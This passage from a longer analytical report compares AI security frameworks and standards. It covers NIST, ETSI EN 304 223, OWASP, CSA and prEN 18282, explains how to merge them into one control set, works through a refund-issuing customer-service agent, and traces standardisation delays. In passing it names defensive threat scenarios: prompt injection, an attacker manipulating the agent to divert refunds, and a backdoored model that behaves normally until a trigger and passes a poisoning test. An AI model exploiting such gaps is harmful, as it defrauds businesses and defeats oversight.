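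Some of the marks Cisco gives itself look generous. Cisco claims full lifecycle scope, but the lifecycle it describes runs from data collection to incident response and doesn't mention retiring the system. It also gives itself a "Yes" for agents and tools. Its list includes attacks such as introducing a rogue agent, but Cisco says in the same report that a dedicated taxonomy for agents is still to come.

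Batzolis and colleagues are more careful, comparing twelve earlier sources on five criteria and explaining what each one means. Seven of the twelve have no stages specific to security, and the other five, including EN 304 223, have them only in part. Ten have no link to governance rules. Only their own model fully meets either criterion, which is almost inevitable because they designed it to fill the gaps the criteria describe. They say that their reading of the rules is interpretive and that others might assign some provisions to different stages.

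The two comparisons conflict on NIST's attack taxonomy. Cisco gives it a "Yes" for lifecycle scope, while Batzolis and colleagues give it a "No" for end-to-end coverage because it includes only training and deployment, not retirement. Both ratings are reasonable under the definitions used, but a manager who saw only one of the tables would think the matter was more settled than it is.

*STRIDE-AI* is an even clearer example of uneven assessment. Its comparison table lists a "key limitation" for each of seven existing approaches, but only a dash for STRIDE-AI itself. The table faults the OWASP list for covering only large language models, yet according to the paper's limitations section, STRIDE-AI is also optimised for those models.

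*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares its proposed method with existing documents on eight dimensions. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the machine-learning security principles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre each get "No" on three. The paper's main complaint is that neither has a mechanism for a machine to turn evidence about a system into the same security result every time. That is true, and such a mechanism would help auditors, but neither document was written to provide one.

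Batzolis and colleagues found that the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 call for most of their evidence late. Of the 33 provisions they sorted, 11 apply while developers are preparing data and building the model, and ten of those shape decisions. The other 22 apply from release onwards, and all of them call for evidence, such as documents and logs. An organisation could therefore satisfy all 22 with thorough records even if it had trained the model on poisoned data. This count also depends on judgement, but it is the most useful one because it covers several documents together, which is how organisations use them.

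The other tables assess each document separately. This is a poor test of partial frameworks, because a gap in the OWASP list does no harm if another document in the set fills it. Cisco's table allows a rough check of combined coverage. An organisation that adopted all four alternatives and took the best rating on each dimension would have "Yes" for AI security and lifecycle scope and "Partial" for the remaining five. The ratings don't show whether two partial documents together fully cover something like the supply chain or both cover the same half of it.

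### What the division gains

Dividing the work lets people write about what they know. Specialists in adversarial machine learning can maintain the attack taxonomy without deciding how a federal agency should document its access rights, and the people who maintain the control catalogue don't have to follow every new paper on poisoning. EN 304 223 covers both subjects in sixteen pages, which is one reason so many of its provisions need a guide.

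Dividing the work among several documents also lets NIST revise one without changing the others. The draft taxonomy adds an index of attacks on agents without requiring changes to the Cyber AI Profile or SP 800-53. To cover the same attacks, ETSI would have to amend the list in EN 304 223 or put them in a companion document, as it is doing for generative AI.

Organisations can also reuse existing work. A bank that already applies SP 800-53 can keep its access controls and check the overlay for what changes. If it uses both predictive and generative AI, NIST intends it to apply the two overlays together. A company that only wants to test a chatbot before launch can use only the OWASP list. But this freedom also lets a company pick the easy parts, and nothing in a partial framework shows customers which parts the company left out.

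### Where the parts fail to meet

Each NIST supplement assumes that other work is already in place: a cybersecurity programme for Megas and colleagues, and a risk management process, organisation-wide controls and the moderate baseline for the overlays. These assumptions are sensible for a large agency, but a company of ten people would have to do most of the work before it could use the advice on AI.

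Neither the overlay outline nor the attack taxonomy has a lifecycle stage for retirement. The outline has three stages (training, deployment and maintenance) and the taxonomy has two. NIST's guidelines on wiping storage media would help, but an engineer following the overlay stage by stage would finish at maintenance with no prompt to look for them. An engineer following EN 304 223 would at least reach a principle on disposal.

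Some systems fit more than one type of AI. NIST treats CV screening as predictive AI, which fairly describes its purpose. But a company may build the screening tool on a language model, like the recruiter's system in David C's example, and the tool then also has the weaknesses of generative AI. NIST's outline for predictive AI recommends checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". David C warns against this comparison for language models. The advice may be sound for a simple statistical model, but a company that used a language model and followed only the predictive overlay could trust a filter too much and miss the advice to restrict what the tool can do.

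The documents also use the same words for different things. The CSF and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework both have a function called Govern. This seems to have caused a mistake in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026), which rates five frameworks against a list of ways that public bodies lose control of AI. The study gives the AI framework a "Partial" for keeping pace with change and cites item GV.OC-04 as the reason. But GV.OC-04 is a CSF item about the services that outsiders expect from an organisation, and the study gives the CSF a "None" on the same test. Compliance staff could confuse the two frameworks in the same way.

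"Moderate" is a priority in the Cyber AI Profile and a level of potential harm in the overlays. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined so that the profile stays useful as the technology changes, although NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines it. The profile's glossary is still empty. The October renaming added to the confusion because NIST left its older publications unchanged. One family of documents now uses both "AI" and "SI", and SI was already the prefix for a group of SP 800-53 controls on system and information integrity. None of these clashes is serious alone, but each could lead two teams to believe wrongly that they agree.

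Some documents also depend on unfinished ones. NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework, and Megas and colleagues are waiting for the revision before including it in the profile's references. *STRIDE-AI* offers reports in line with ISO/IEC 27090 but cites a draft of that standard. The overlay outline refers to attacks by their numbers in the 2025 taxonomy, so if NIST renumbers them in the new edition, somebody will have to update every entry.

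No publisher is responsible for the whole set. MITRE, OWASP, Google and ISO each maintain their own documents, and NIST leaves organisations to decide their priorities and how to achieve them. Responsibility for an individual system can also get lost. Batzolis and colleagues identify three points where it passes from one group to another: from the data team to the model team, from the model team to those who release the model, and from the provider to the organisation that runs it. At the first, no outsider checks that the records of the data's origins are complete. At the last, the organisation that runs the system becomes responsible for human oversight and logging, but usually cannot see the provider's earlier decisions. EN 304 223 doesn't solve this problem, but it puts the duties of the provider and the organisation that runs the system in one text.

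A company that deploys an AI agent in December 2026 can find plenty about attacks, including OWASP's list for agents and NIST's draft index, but less on what to do about them. Soon after the Cyber AI Profile appeared, Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE that the profile had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. NIST plans to address agents in two of its five planned overlays, but both are in the volume scheduled for release last. Until that volume appears, the company has to choose its own safeguards from the general catalogue. Least privilege is an obvious place to start, and the company would have found it sooner in provision 5.1.2-6 of EN 304 223.

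## Combining several frameworks into one set of controls

An organisation that uses several frameworks can merge them into one list of controls. Its engineers then limit an agent's permissions once, and the organisation uses the same evidence for ETSI's provision, NIST's control and a customer's questionnaire. To build the list, someone has to make a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one document to items in another.

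### The procedure

The team first decides which documents to include. Saxton gives each document one of three verdicts (adopt, adapt or not adopt) and records the reason and what adoption would require of the organisation, which people rarely write down.

The team then breaks each document into single requirements and lists them with their identifiers. A provision with both a "shall" and a "should" becomes two entries. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) explain in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, NIST's guide to making crosswalks (IR 8477), that matching a requirement to the 20 families of controls in SP 800-53 is quick but not very useful, while matching at the most detailed level can take more time than is practical.

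Next, the team looks for matches. The 72 provisions of EN 304 223 and the 106 outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework make 7,632 possible pairs, so in practice specialists search by subject. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct matches. They also recommend writing down beforehand who will use the crosswalk and why, then asking other specialists to review a sample, because one person's bias can otherwise affect the whole table.

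For each match, the team records how the two items relate. Many crosswalks leave this out. If a table only links a rule on identity to AC-02, the SP 800-53 control on managing accounts, readers can't tell whether the two are equivalent or one is a small part of the other. Scarfone and colleagues describe several ways to record relations, and the most useful one for merging controls uses five relations from set theory.

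| Relation of a requirement to the organisation's control | Meaning | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both have the same content | Uses the control as it is |
| Subset | The control contains the whole requirement and more | Uses the control as it is |
| Superset | The requirement contains the whole control and more | Adds what is missing |
| Intersects with | Each contains something the other lacks | Finds out what is missing and adds it |
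| No relationship | They do not overlap | Writes a new control |

How two requirements relate depends on whether the team compares their wording, meaning or practical result. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST requirements on managing credentials that are identical except that a few words are in a different order and one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The two intersect when compared by wording but are equal when compared by meaning, provided that both words refer to the same people. The table therefore needs to show the basis of comparison as well as the relation.

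None of the five relations marks a contradiction. If one document requires a company to keep logs for at least a year and another requires it to delete them after six months, a specialist might well record "intersects with", the same relation used for two compatible rules. Another of NIST's styles has a "contrary" relation for this, and a team merging controls would benefit from using it.

The team can now merge duplicates into one control that keeps the identifiers of all its sources, of which there may be many. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links AC-02 to eleven controls in the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. Ten concern identity and access, and one concerns logging. Where sources set different numbers, the strictest usually satisfies them all, so a monthly review also meets a requirement for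 a quarterly one. Where requirements conflict, someone with the authority to decide must do so, sometimes with a lawyer's help.

Each merged control also needs an owner and evidence. The owner should be able to change the system, and an outsider should be able to check the evidence, such as an export of an account's permissions. One export can serve several audits if it covers the right system and period.

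When a source changes, the team repeats the work for the affected items. For example, Open Security Architecture's table covers version 1.0.3 of the CSA matrix, but the CSA has since released version 1.1, which adds four controls and revises some wording.

### The arithmetic of a common set

Mapping n frameworks directly to one another takes n(n − 1)/2 tables, because each framework pairs with n − 1 others and each table covers two frameworks. Mapping each framework to one common set of controls takes n tables. For 25 frameworks, direct mapping takes 300 tables and the common set takes 25.

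The saving is much smaller for most organisations. With three frameworks, both methods take three tables. With four, direct mapping takes six tables and a common set takes four. The common set also takes work to write, so it is worthwhile mainly for publishers who cover dozens of frameworks, such as the project behind the Secure Controls Framework, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. Version 2026.1 of the catalogue covers 250 laws, regulations and frameworks, which would take 31,125 tables to map directly to one another.

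If one of 25 frameworks changes, a team that maps the frameworks directly to each other has to check 24 tables, while a team that maps them all to a common set of controls has to check only one. But if the common set changes, the second team has to check all 25 of its tables.

### Two common sets for AI

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. It links the frameworks through a shared list of vulnerabilities rather than a shared set of controls, so a reader can look up prompt injection and find the relevant controls in each framework.

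Mapping controls to vulnerabilities helps a company find controls it lacks, but it helps less with merging controls from different frameworks, because two controls listed against the same vulnerability may have nothing else in common. For example, filtering incoming text and restricting a model's tools both address prompt injection, but a company that does one has not done the other.

Fifty-one vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make 1,275 combinations. At an assumed five minutes each, one person would need about 106 hours to work through them, before any review. The crosswalk also keeps growing. *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by Guilherme Junior, describes an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities and gives the number of frameworks as 17, 20 and 23 in different places. That version offers companies that select the frameworks they implement a coverage score in 60 seconds. The score can show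 what the chosen documents cover, but not whether the company's controls work.

The CSA's AI Controls Matrix is closer to what an organisation needs to merge frameworks, because its common set consists of controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 controls in 18 domains, covering the lifecycle from preparation to retirement. The CSA provides separate guidance for five roles, including model providers and customers. The matrix also contains the CSA's existing cloud security catalogue, so companies already using that catalogue can extend it to AI.

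*Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that the CSA describes the matrix as the first vendor-neutral framework for AI security and governance. That claim is doubtful, since NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are also vendor-neutral, and the CSA maps its matrix to both.

Bregkou reports how many of the 247 controls have a counterpart in each of five other frameworks or groups of frameworks. BSI AIC4 is a German catalogue for AI in the cloud, and AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents.

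| Compared with | Full counterpart | Partial counterpart | No counterpart | CSA's rating of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

These figures show how much of the CSA's matrix each framework covers. They don't show how much of a framework the matrix covers, because a short law could fall entirely within the matrix and still leave 200 of the matrix's controls without a counterpart. A company that wants to know which of its duties under the AI Act it would meet by adopting the matrix needs a count based on the Act's requirements instead.

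The CSA's ratings are also somewhat generous. AIUC-1 gets "High" although 104 controls have no counterpart in it, more than for the AI Act. Bregkou explains that AIUC-1 leaves 97 of those controls to general security standards by design. NIST's AI frameworks get the lowest rating, although Bregkou says they also leave infrastructure security to SP 800-53 by design. A lower rating may be right because they contain far fewer full counterparts, but the CSA has not applied the same rule to AIUC-1 and the NIST frameworks.

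A standard's good match with one document may also be weak evidence that it matches another. Bregkou counts identity among the areas that AIUC-1 covers well. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) compares the standard with OWASP's ten risks for agents and lists agent identity among eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements. Both can be right, because OWASP started from attacks on agents while the CSA started from a catalogue that grew out of cloud security.

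### What a mapping loses

Saxton's AI Adoption Controls Framework shows the losses more clearly, because Saxton counts how many of the other documents' requirements it meets. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) lists 72 items from NIST's framework. Saxton's controls, applied at the third level of their scale, meet 47 of them (65%) directly and the other 25 only in part. Saxton's *ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) makes the same comparison for 65 items in the ISO standard, and the controls meet 48 (74%) directly and 17 in part.

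Every item has at least a partial match, but a partial match can leave out something important. NIST asks organisations to build the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and privacy, into their policies. Saxton has controls for adopting principles and for setting permitted uses, but none that requires the full set of characteristics in the policies. A company that recorded this item only as "covered" would miss the gap. Saxton's notes list what is lacking in such cases, which many crosswalks do not.

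These are one person's judgements, drafted with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed by Saxton the next day. A day is not long to check 137 items. The Secure Controls Framework's publishers use only human specialists, and their *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* argues that this produces better work. Most of its reasons concern copyright and patents, however, and it gives no error rates for either method, so it doesn't show which one makes fewer mistakes.

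Chaining two mappings loses more direct matches than using either one alone. Suppose a company has one table that maps NIST's framework to Saxton's controls and another that maps those controls to ISO/IEC 42001, but no table that maps NIST directly to ISO. If 65% of items keep a direct match in the first step and 74% in the second, and the two rates are independent, then about 48% (0.65 × 0.74) keep one through both steps, or roughly 35 of NIST's 72 items.

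The calculation only illustrates the problem. Saxton's 74% is the share of ISO items with a direct control, which may differ from the share of controls that lead to an ISO item. The two rates are also probably not independent, since subjects such as staff roles are easy to match in any document. Even with the same rates, the share matched at both steps could be anywhere from 39% to 65%, depending on how many items fail at both.

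Whether mappings can be chained also depends on the kind of relation. If a requirement is a subset of a control, and that control is a subset of another, the requirement is also a subset of the second control, as long as both tables use the same basis of comparison. "Intersects with" doesn't carry over in this way. A rule on logging and passwords overlaps with a rule on passwords and training, which overlaps with a rule on training and disposal, but the first and last have nothing in common. Scarfone and colleagues also warn that the way one control supports another may differ from one link in the chain to the next. For legal duties and serious risks, mapping the two documents directly is safer.

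### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can read orders and issue refunds. The shop draws on EN 304 223, SP 800-53, OWASP's AI Exchange and a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project on applying existing identity standards to agents.

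Much of the paper consists of questions. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has summarised the comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still taking feedback. The shop can use the paper to check its thinking, but the paper doesn't yet give it anything to conform to.

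**Identity.** The sources largely duplicate one another here. SP 800-53 requires the shop to manage accounts and their privileges (AC-02), EN 304 223 requires tools for authenticating AI assets, and Booth and colleagues want systems to be able to distinguish agents from people. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the paper's authors, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The post warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell who did what.

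The shop still has to decide whose authority the agent uses. Booth and colleagues propose linking agents to specific users so that the users can delegate access. This suits an employee whose agent manages their calendar. But the refund agent's user is a customer, who has no power to issue refunds and so can't delegate it. That authority has to come from the shop, and the customer's identity determines which orders the agent may see.

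**Permissions.** EN 304 223's permissions provision and SP 800-53's least-privilege control (AC-06) nearly duplicate each other, and neither specifies how large a refund the shop's agent may issue. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. For refunds, the shop can put the limits in the payment service, where the agent can't change them. The service can check that the order belongs to the verified customer and return money only to the original payment method, so an attacker who manipulates the model still can't collect someone else's refund.

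SP 800-53 includes an optional control for dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve whatever actions the organisation chooses. But NIST warns in its post that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because the shop chooses which actions need approval. It can let small refunds through without approval and send larger ones to an employee.

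A published common set could mislead the shop here. The Secure Controls Framework matches dual authorisation to a rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive systems. It correctly records the relation as "intersects with" and gives it a strength of 5 out of 10. If the shop implemented only the common control, two people would have to approve a change to the refund software, but nobody would have to approve a £5,000 refund.

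EN 304 223 requires operators to log system and user actions. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of the AI Exchange, gives much more detail. It recommends recording the agent's identity, the type and target of each action, the decision to permit or deny it, the reason and the outcome, in storage that the agent cannot modify. OWASP also suggests logging the agent's stated plan, but cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

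An investigator may need the full prompts, but ETSI's guide discourages companies from keeping them for privacy reasons. The shop can keep the conversations for a short time and the action log for longer.

**Withdrawal of access.** AC-02 covers disabling accounts, and EN 304 223 covers deleting data and configuration details at the end of a system's life. Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should revoke an agent's keys, and suggest that SCIM, an existing standard, could help revoke its identity across several systems. NIST's post recommends short-lived credentials, which limit the damage if someone steals one.

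The common set would again give the shop little help. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-160 Volume 2, Revision 1* (2026) lists no applicable control for two optional additions to AC-02, on changing privileges and managing accounts dynamically. Both additions are useful for agents that exist only for a single task.

The merged control could look like this:

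| Part | Rule | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account and never uses a person's password. Each session records the verified customer and the manager responsible for refunds. | Head of customer service | Account register and a sample of sessions |
| Permissions | The shop assesses the risk of each permission before granting it. The agent can read only the verified customer's orders. It can refund up to £100 per customer in 30 days, to the original payment method. An employee approves anything more. | Payments engineer | Permission export and test refunds that should fail |
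| Logging | The shop logs every customer request, agent action and employee approval, with the decision, reason and outcome, where the agent cannot alter the record. It keeps the log for a year and conversations for 30 days, or until an investigation ends. | Security engineer | Sample log entries and storage settings |
| Withdrawal | The agent's credentials expire after 15 minutes. The duty manager can disable the account at any time, which also stops refunds that the payment service has not yet sent. At retirement, the shop deletes the account, keys and configuration. | Duty manager | Record of a quarterly drill |

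The shop then records how the sources relate to its control, so that it knows what remains to be done:

| Source item | Relation to the merged control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, permissions (5.1.2-6) | Subset | Nothing for this agent |
| EN 304 223, logging (5.4.2-1) | Subset | Nothing for this agent |
| SP 800-53, accounts (AC-02) | Intersects with | Regular reviews of accounts |
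| SP 800-53, dual authorisation | Intersects with | A second approver, if the shop adopts this option |
| OWASP, log of agent actions | Intersects with | Reference numbers linking actions across sessions |
| NCCoE concept paper | None recorded | Another look when the centre publishes guidance |

The shop had to choose all the numbers itself. It also had to think of setting a 30-day total, because an attacker could otherwise split a large refund into many small ones. And it had to consider what happens to refunds already in progress when someone disables the agent. These are business rules, so a general security document could hardly supply the figures, but a reminder to set them would have helped.

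A harder problem is that the customer may also be using an agent. Booth and colleagues exclude outside agents from untrusted sources from the project's first phase, although they may cover public-facing agents later. According to NIST's post, a business may be unable to tell such an agent from a person, especially if the customer has shared a password with it. The shop's records could then show that a verified customer requested a refund, even though the customer's agent had requested it without their knowledge.

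### A private standard and its upkeep

Inside an organisation, a common control set works as a private single standard. The shop's payments engineer will follow the merged rule and may never read SP 800-53. If the compliance team has misread a source, everyone who relies on the rule repeats the mistake. The set has no authority outside the organisation. An auditor certifying the shop against ISO/IEC 42001 will still check the ISO requirements, so the shop has to keep the record linking each rule to its sources.

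Some published sets of controls have become standards in their own right. Bregkou invites companies to submit a self-assessment against the AI Controls Matrix to a CSA registry, or to get certified through an outside audit. Secure Controls Framework's *SCF 2025.3* states that most of that version's new controls concern AI governance, and that volunteers developed them for risks that no law, regulation or recognised standard addresses. A company that adopts the framework therefore follows new rules written by its contributors as well as restatements of existing rules.

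Using such a set costs little. The Secure Controls Framework offers its mappings as free PDFs and sells them all as editable spreadsheets for $25. Maintaining one is harder. STIG Viewer's *Compliance Scope*, an entry in an online copy of the framework, gives the latest version's total as 1,534 controls. The framework's publishers also have to follow changes in about 250 sources. A large bank or cloud provider can pay staff to maintain a smaller set for its own use. AI assistance reduces the work of drafting, as Saxton's two cross-references show, but someone who knows both documents still has to check each match.

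A company of ten people can't keep up that work for long. It could use a published set of controls, but it would then depend on the publisher's interpretations. In a plan for a client, Saxton avoids a similar dependence by using only published frameworks, so that the client can check and repeat the work without a consultant.

The company could also use EN 304 223 as the common set. ETSI maintains the provisions, so the company would only need to map its customers' and regulators' requirements to them. It would have to add ordinary security controls and specific rules for agents, such as the refund limit. Whichever set it uses, the company should read the original text behind the few controls whose failure would harm it most, because a control matched as "intersects with" could lack the rule it needs.

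## How long standards take and what organisations do meanwhile

An organisation relies on publishers to finish their standards, whether it follows one or merges several. By December 2026, EN 304 223 had been available for a year. But NIST had not finished its AI profile or any of its AI overlays, and the European standard meant to support the AI Act's security rules was still a draft.

### From a proposal to a published standard

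A European standard that supports a law usually starts with a request from the European Commission to one or more of three recognised bodies: ETSI, CEN (most industries) and CENELEC (electrical technology). The request names the legal duties that the standard must cover and sets a deadline. A technical committee then decides to write a particular document and assigns it to a working group of experts appointed by the national standards bodies.

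When the draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for enquiry so that people outside the committee can look for mistakes and for rules that wouldn't work in their own organisations. The enquiry for the AI security standard lasted two months, according to the project page for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) ("prEN" marks a draft European Standard). The working group normally deals with the comments, and the national bodies then vote formally on the corrected text. The vote matters to them because they must adopt the result unaltered as a national standard.

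After publication, the standard gains legal force only if the European Commission finds that it covers what the law requires and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission described these steps in a reply to the EU's ombudsman in February 2026. It added that its officials attend the committee's meetings and comment on drafts, but may not interfere with the technical content as long as the text meets its legal aims.

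NIST has a simpler procedure. It publishes a concept paper, then one or more drafts for comment, and then a final version. The concept paper lets people object to the plan before anyone has written much. NIST decides which comments to accept, so it needs no vote among national bodies, and nobody has to check its guidance against a law because the guidance is voluntary. So far NIST has not been the fastest of the three publishers, although this procedure should make it so.

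### The dates

| Document | Step | Date | Months since the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | UK government consults on a draft code | May 2024 | 0 |
| | UK government publishes the code | January 2025 | 8 |
| | ETSI publishes a technical specification | April 2025 | 11 |
| | ETSI publishes the European Standard | December 2025 | 19 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Concept paper | February 2025 | 0 |
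| | Preliminary draft | December 2025 | 10 |
| | NIST still reviewing comments | November 2026 | 21 |
| NIST's control overlays | Concept paper | August 2025 | 0 |
| | Outline of one overlay out of five | January 2026 | 5 |
| | Still no full draft on the project page | December 2026 | 16 |
| prEN 18282 | Commission requests AI standards | May 2023 | 0 |
| | CEN and CENELEC start the project | October 2024 | 17 |
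| | Enquiry opens | May 2026 | 36 |
| | Enquiry closes | July 2026 | 38 |
| | Still in development | October 2026 | 41 |

The starting points are not equivalent. EN 304 223 took 19 months counting from the UK government's draft, but 25 months counting from the November 2023 guidelines behind that draft.

The European count includes 17 months before work on the security standard began. DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, gives the start as 2 October 2024, though another DIN page gives 5 November. The Commission had sent its request before the AI Act was final, and the Act was not published until July 2024, so the committee spent its first year without a settled law to write for. Even counting from October 2024, CEN and CENELEC took 19 months to reach the enquiry. The UK government and ETSI took the same time to go from a public consultation to a finished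 European Standard.

NIST produced a first draft of the profile quickly, but progress slowed afterwards. In a post about its January 2026 workshop, NIST reported more than 1,400 comments. At half an hour each, one person would need 700 hours to review them, or about four months of full-time work. A team could finish much sooner, so the number of comments alone doesn't explain the delay.

Some of the comments are hard to reconcile. Participants wanted help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations, but they also asked NIST to leave out details so specific that they would soon be out of date. They also wanted more examples involving agents. NIST held its last working session on the profile in May 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be the initial public draft, so the final profile is probably at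 least one more round of comments away.

The overlays have progressed even less. NIST asked for initial feedback on its outline by 13 February 2026, to consider for a first public draft. The only later news on the project page is the change of name in October.

### Why ETSI finished first

ETSI started from the UK government's code, which had already been through consultation and revision, and published its technical specification only three months after the code came out. A technical specification needs approval only from the responsible ETSI committee, whereas a European Standard also has to go to the national standards bodies. That second step took eight months, so ETSI spent most of its time raising the text's status.

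The general wording also helped. National bodies can agree fairly easily that access controls should be "appropriate", because each can imagine its own companies complying. Agreeing on a list of controls or a number of days would be much harder.

CEN and CENELEC have less freedom to be vague, because the European Commission assesses harmonised standards, those written at its request to support EU law, against a checklist. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product and its design, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 304 223 would do badly on this checklist because it relies on words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate", and its first principle is about training staff.

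In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of CEN and CENELEC's existing draft AI standards. They found problems mainly with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. ETSI did not have to pass such a review because the Commission had not asked it for the standard.

CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft that went to enquiry in May 2026, is about 55 pages long, more than three times the length of EN 304 223, although it covers fewer systems. It is meant for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools and safety components of some products, but organisations can also use it for other AI systems. It supports one paragraph of the AI Act, Article 15(5), on cybersecurity.

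prEN 18282 covers the whole lifecycle but only the threats specific to AI. The main part deals with five problems: data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components (model poisoning), adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each one, it sets out measures to prevent the problem, detect it, respond to it, resolve it and limit its effects. A separate chapter on testing covers such things as what an attacker might already know about the system and what counts as a pass. EN 304 223 requires security testing but leaves nearly all of this to the organisation.

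Even with the additional time, prEN 18282 leaves some decisions to companies' judgement. It acknowledges that techniques for securing AI are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than others. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a company can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The section on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, which seems short given how many companies now build products on language models.

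The scope excludes general cybersecurity, the part that existing standards cover best, and EN 304 223 largely excludes it too. The difference in speed therefore can't be due to one committee having to rewrite those standards.

ETSI's policy of publishing its standards free of charge probably increased their use more than it sped up their writing. An engineer can download EN 304 223 and start using it the same day. DIN sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). That price is negligible for a large company, but a company of ten people may hesitate to pay it for a text that could change.

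ETSI produced EN 304 223 quickly, but left more work to the organisations that use it. They have to decide what is appropriate and find their own rules for agents. Conforming to the standard also gives them no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission sent its AI standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. A company that adopted the standard in December 2025 has had a year of better organised security, but if it sells high-risk systems, it may have to test and document them again under prEN 18282.

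### Publishing first and correcting later

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the AI standards. The original deadline was April 2025 and the revised one was August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

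The boards asked for a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish. They would deal with any enquiry comments in the next version, which the committee would begin preparing immediately after publication.

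This saves the time needed to vote and, probably more importantly, to agree on corrections. But CEN and CENELEC could also publish a standard with mistakes that somebody has already pointed out. Suppose a security tester comments that a test for poisoned data would miss a model that behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger. The working group would usually consider the comment before the vote, but under the exceptional procedure the test could be published unchanged, and a company with such a model could pass it.

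The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, and the European Parliament or a member state could formally object after citation. But these checks are mainly about whether the standard satisfies the law. Officials might notice the weak test, but they are less likely to than specialists who had already read the tester's comment.

There is still a good argument for the decision. Security standards always have gaps, and a company might be better off with a slightly faulty test in 2026 than a better one in 2028. The argument depends on the next version arriving soon. CEN and CENELEC promised to start it at once but gave no completion date.

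The first result is a standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. According to CEN's catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry began on 30 October 2025, and the European Parliament reports that the standard was published in October 2026. The process from enquiry to publication therefore took about a year, even with the exceptional measures. The Parliament also reports that the other requested standards were still in development at that point, which left CEN and CENELEC just over two months to meet their own target.

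If prEN 18282 takes as long from the opening of its enquiry, it will appear around May 2027. This is a rough estimate from one case. The security draft is more technical than a standard on management procedures, and the Commission will also need time to assess it.

### The effect on the law

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2027. Companies would have had to comply without the standards meant to explain how. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed making the date these rules start to apply depend on when harmonised standards and other support are available.

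The law that the Council and Parliament adopted on 29 May 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months, respectively. The European Parliament lists the missing standards as one reason for the delay. If prEN 18282 appears in May 2027, the Commission will have about seven months to assess and cite it before the first date, and companies will have to apply it in the same period. People whose job applications go through an AI system will also have to wait 16 months longer for the legal protections, including the duty to secure the system against attack.

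The Commission blames the standards system more generally. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, an article from a German occupational-safety commission, reports that the European Commission counts long delays in standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the EU's single market. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

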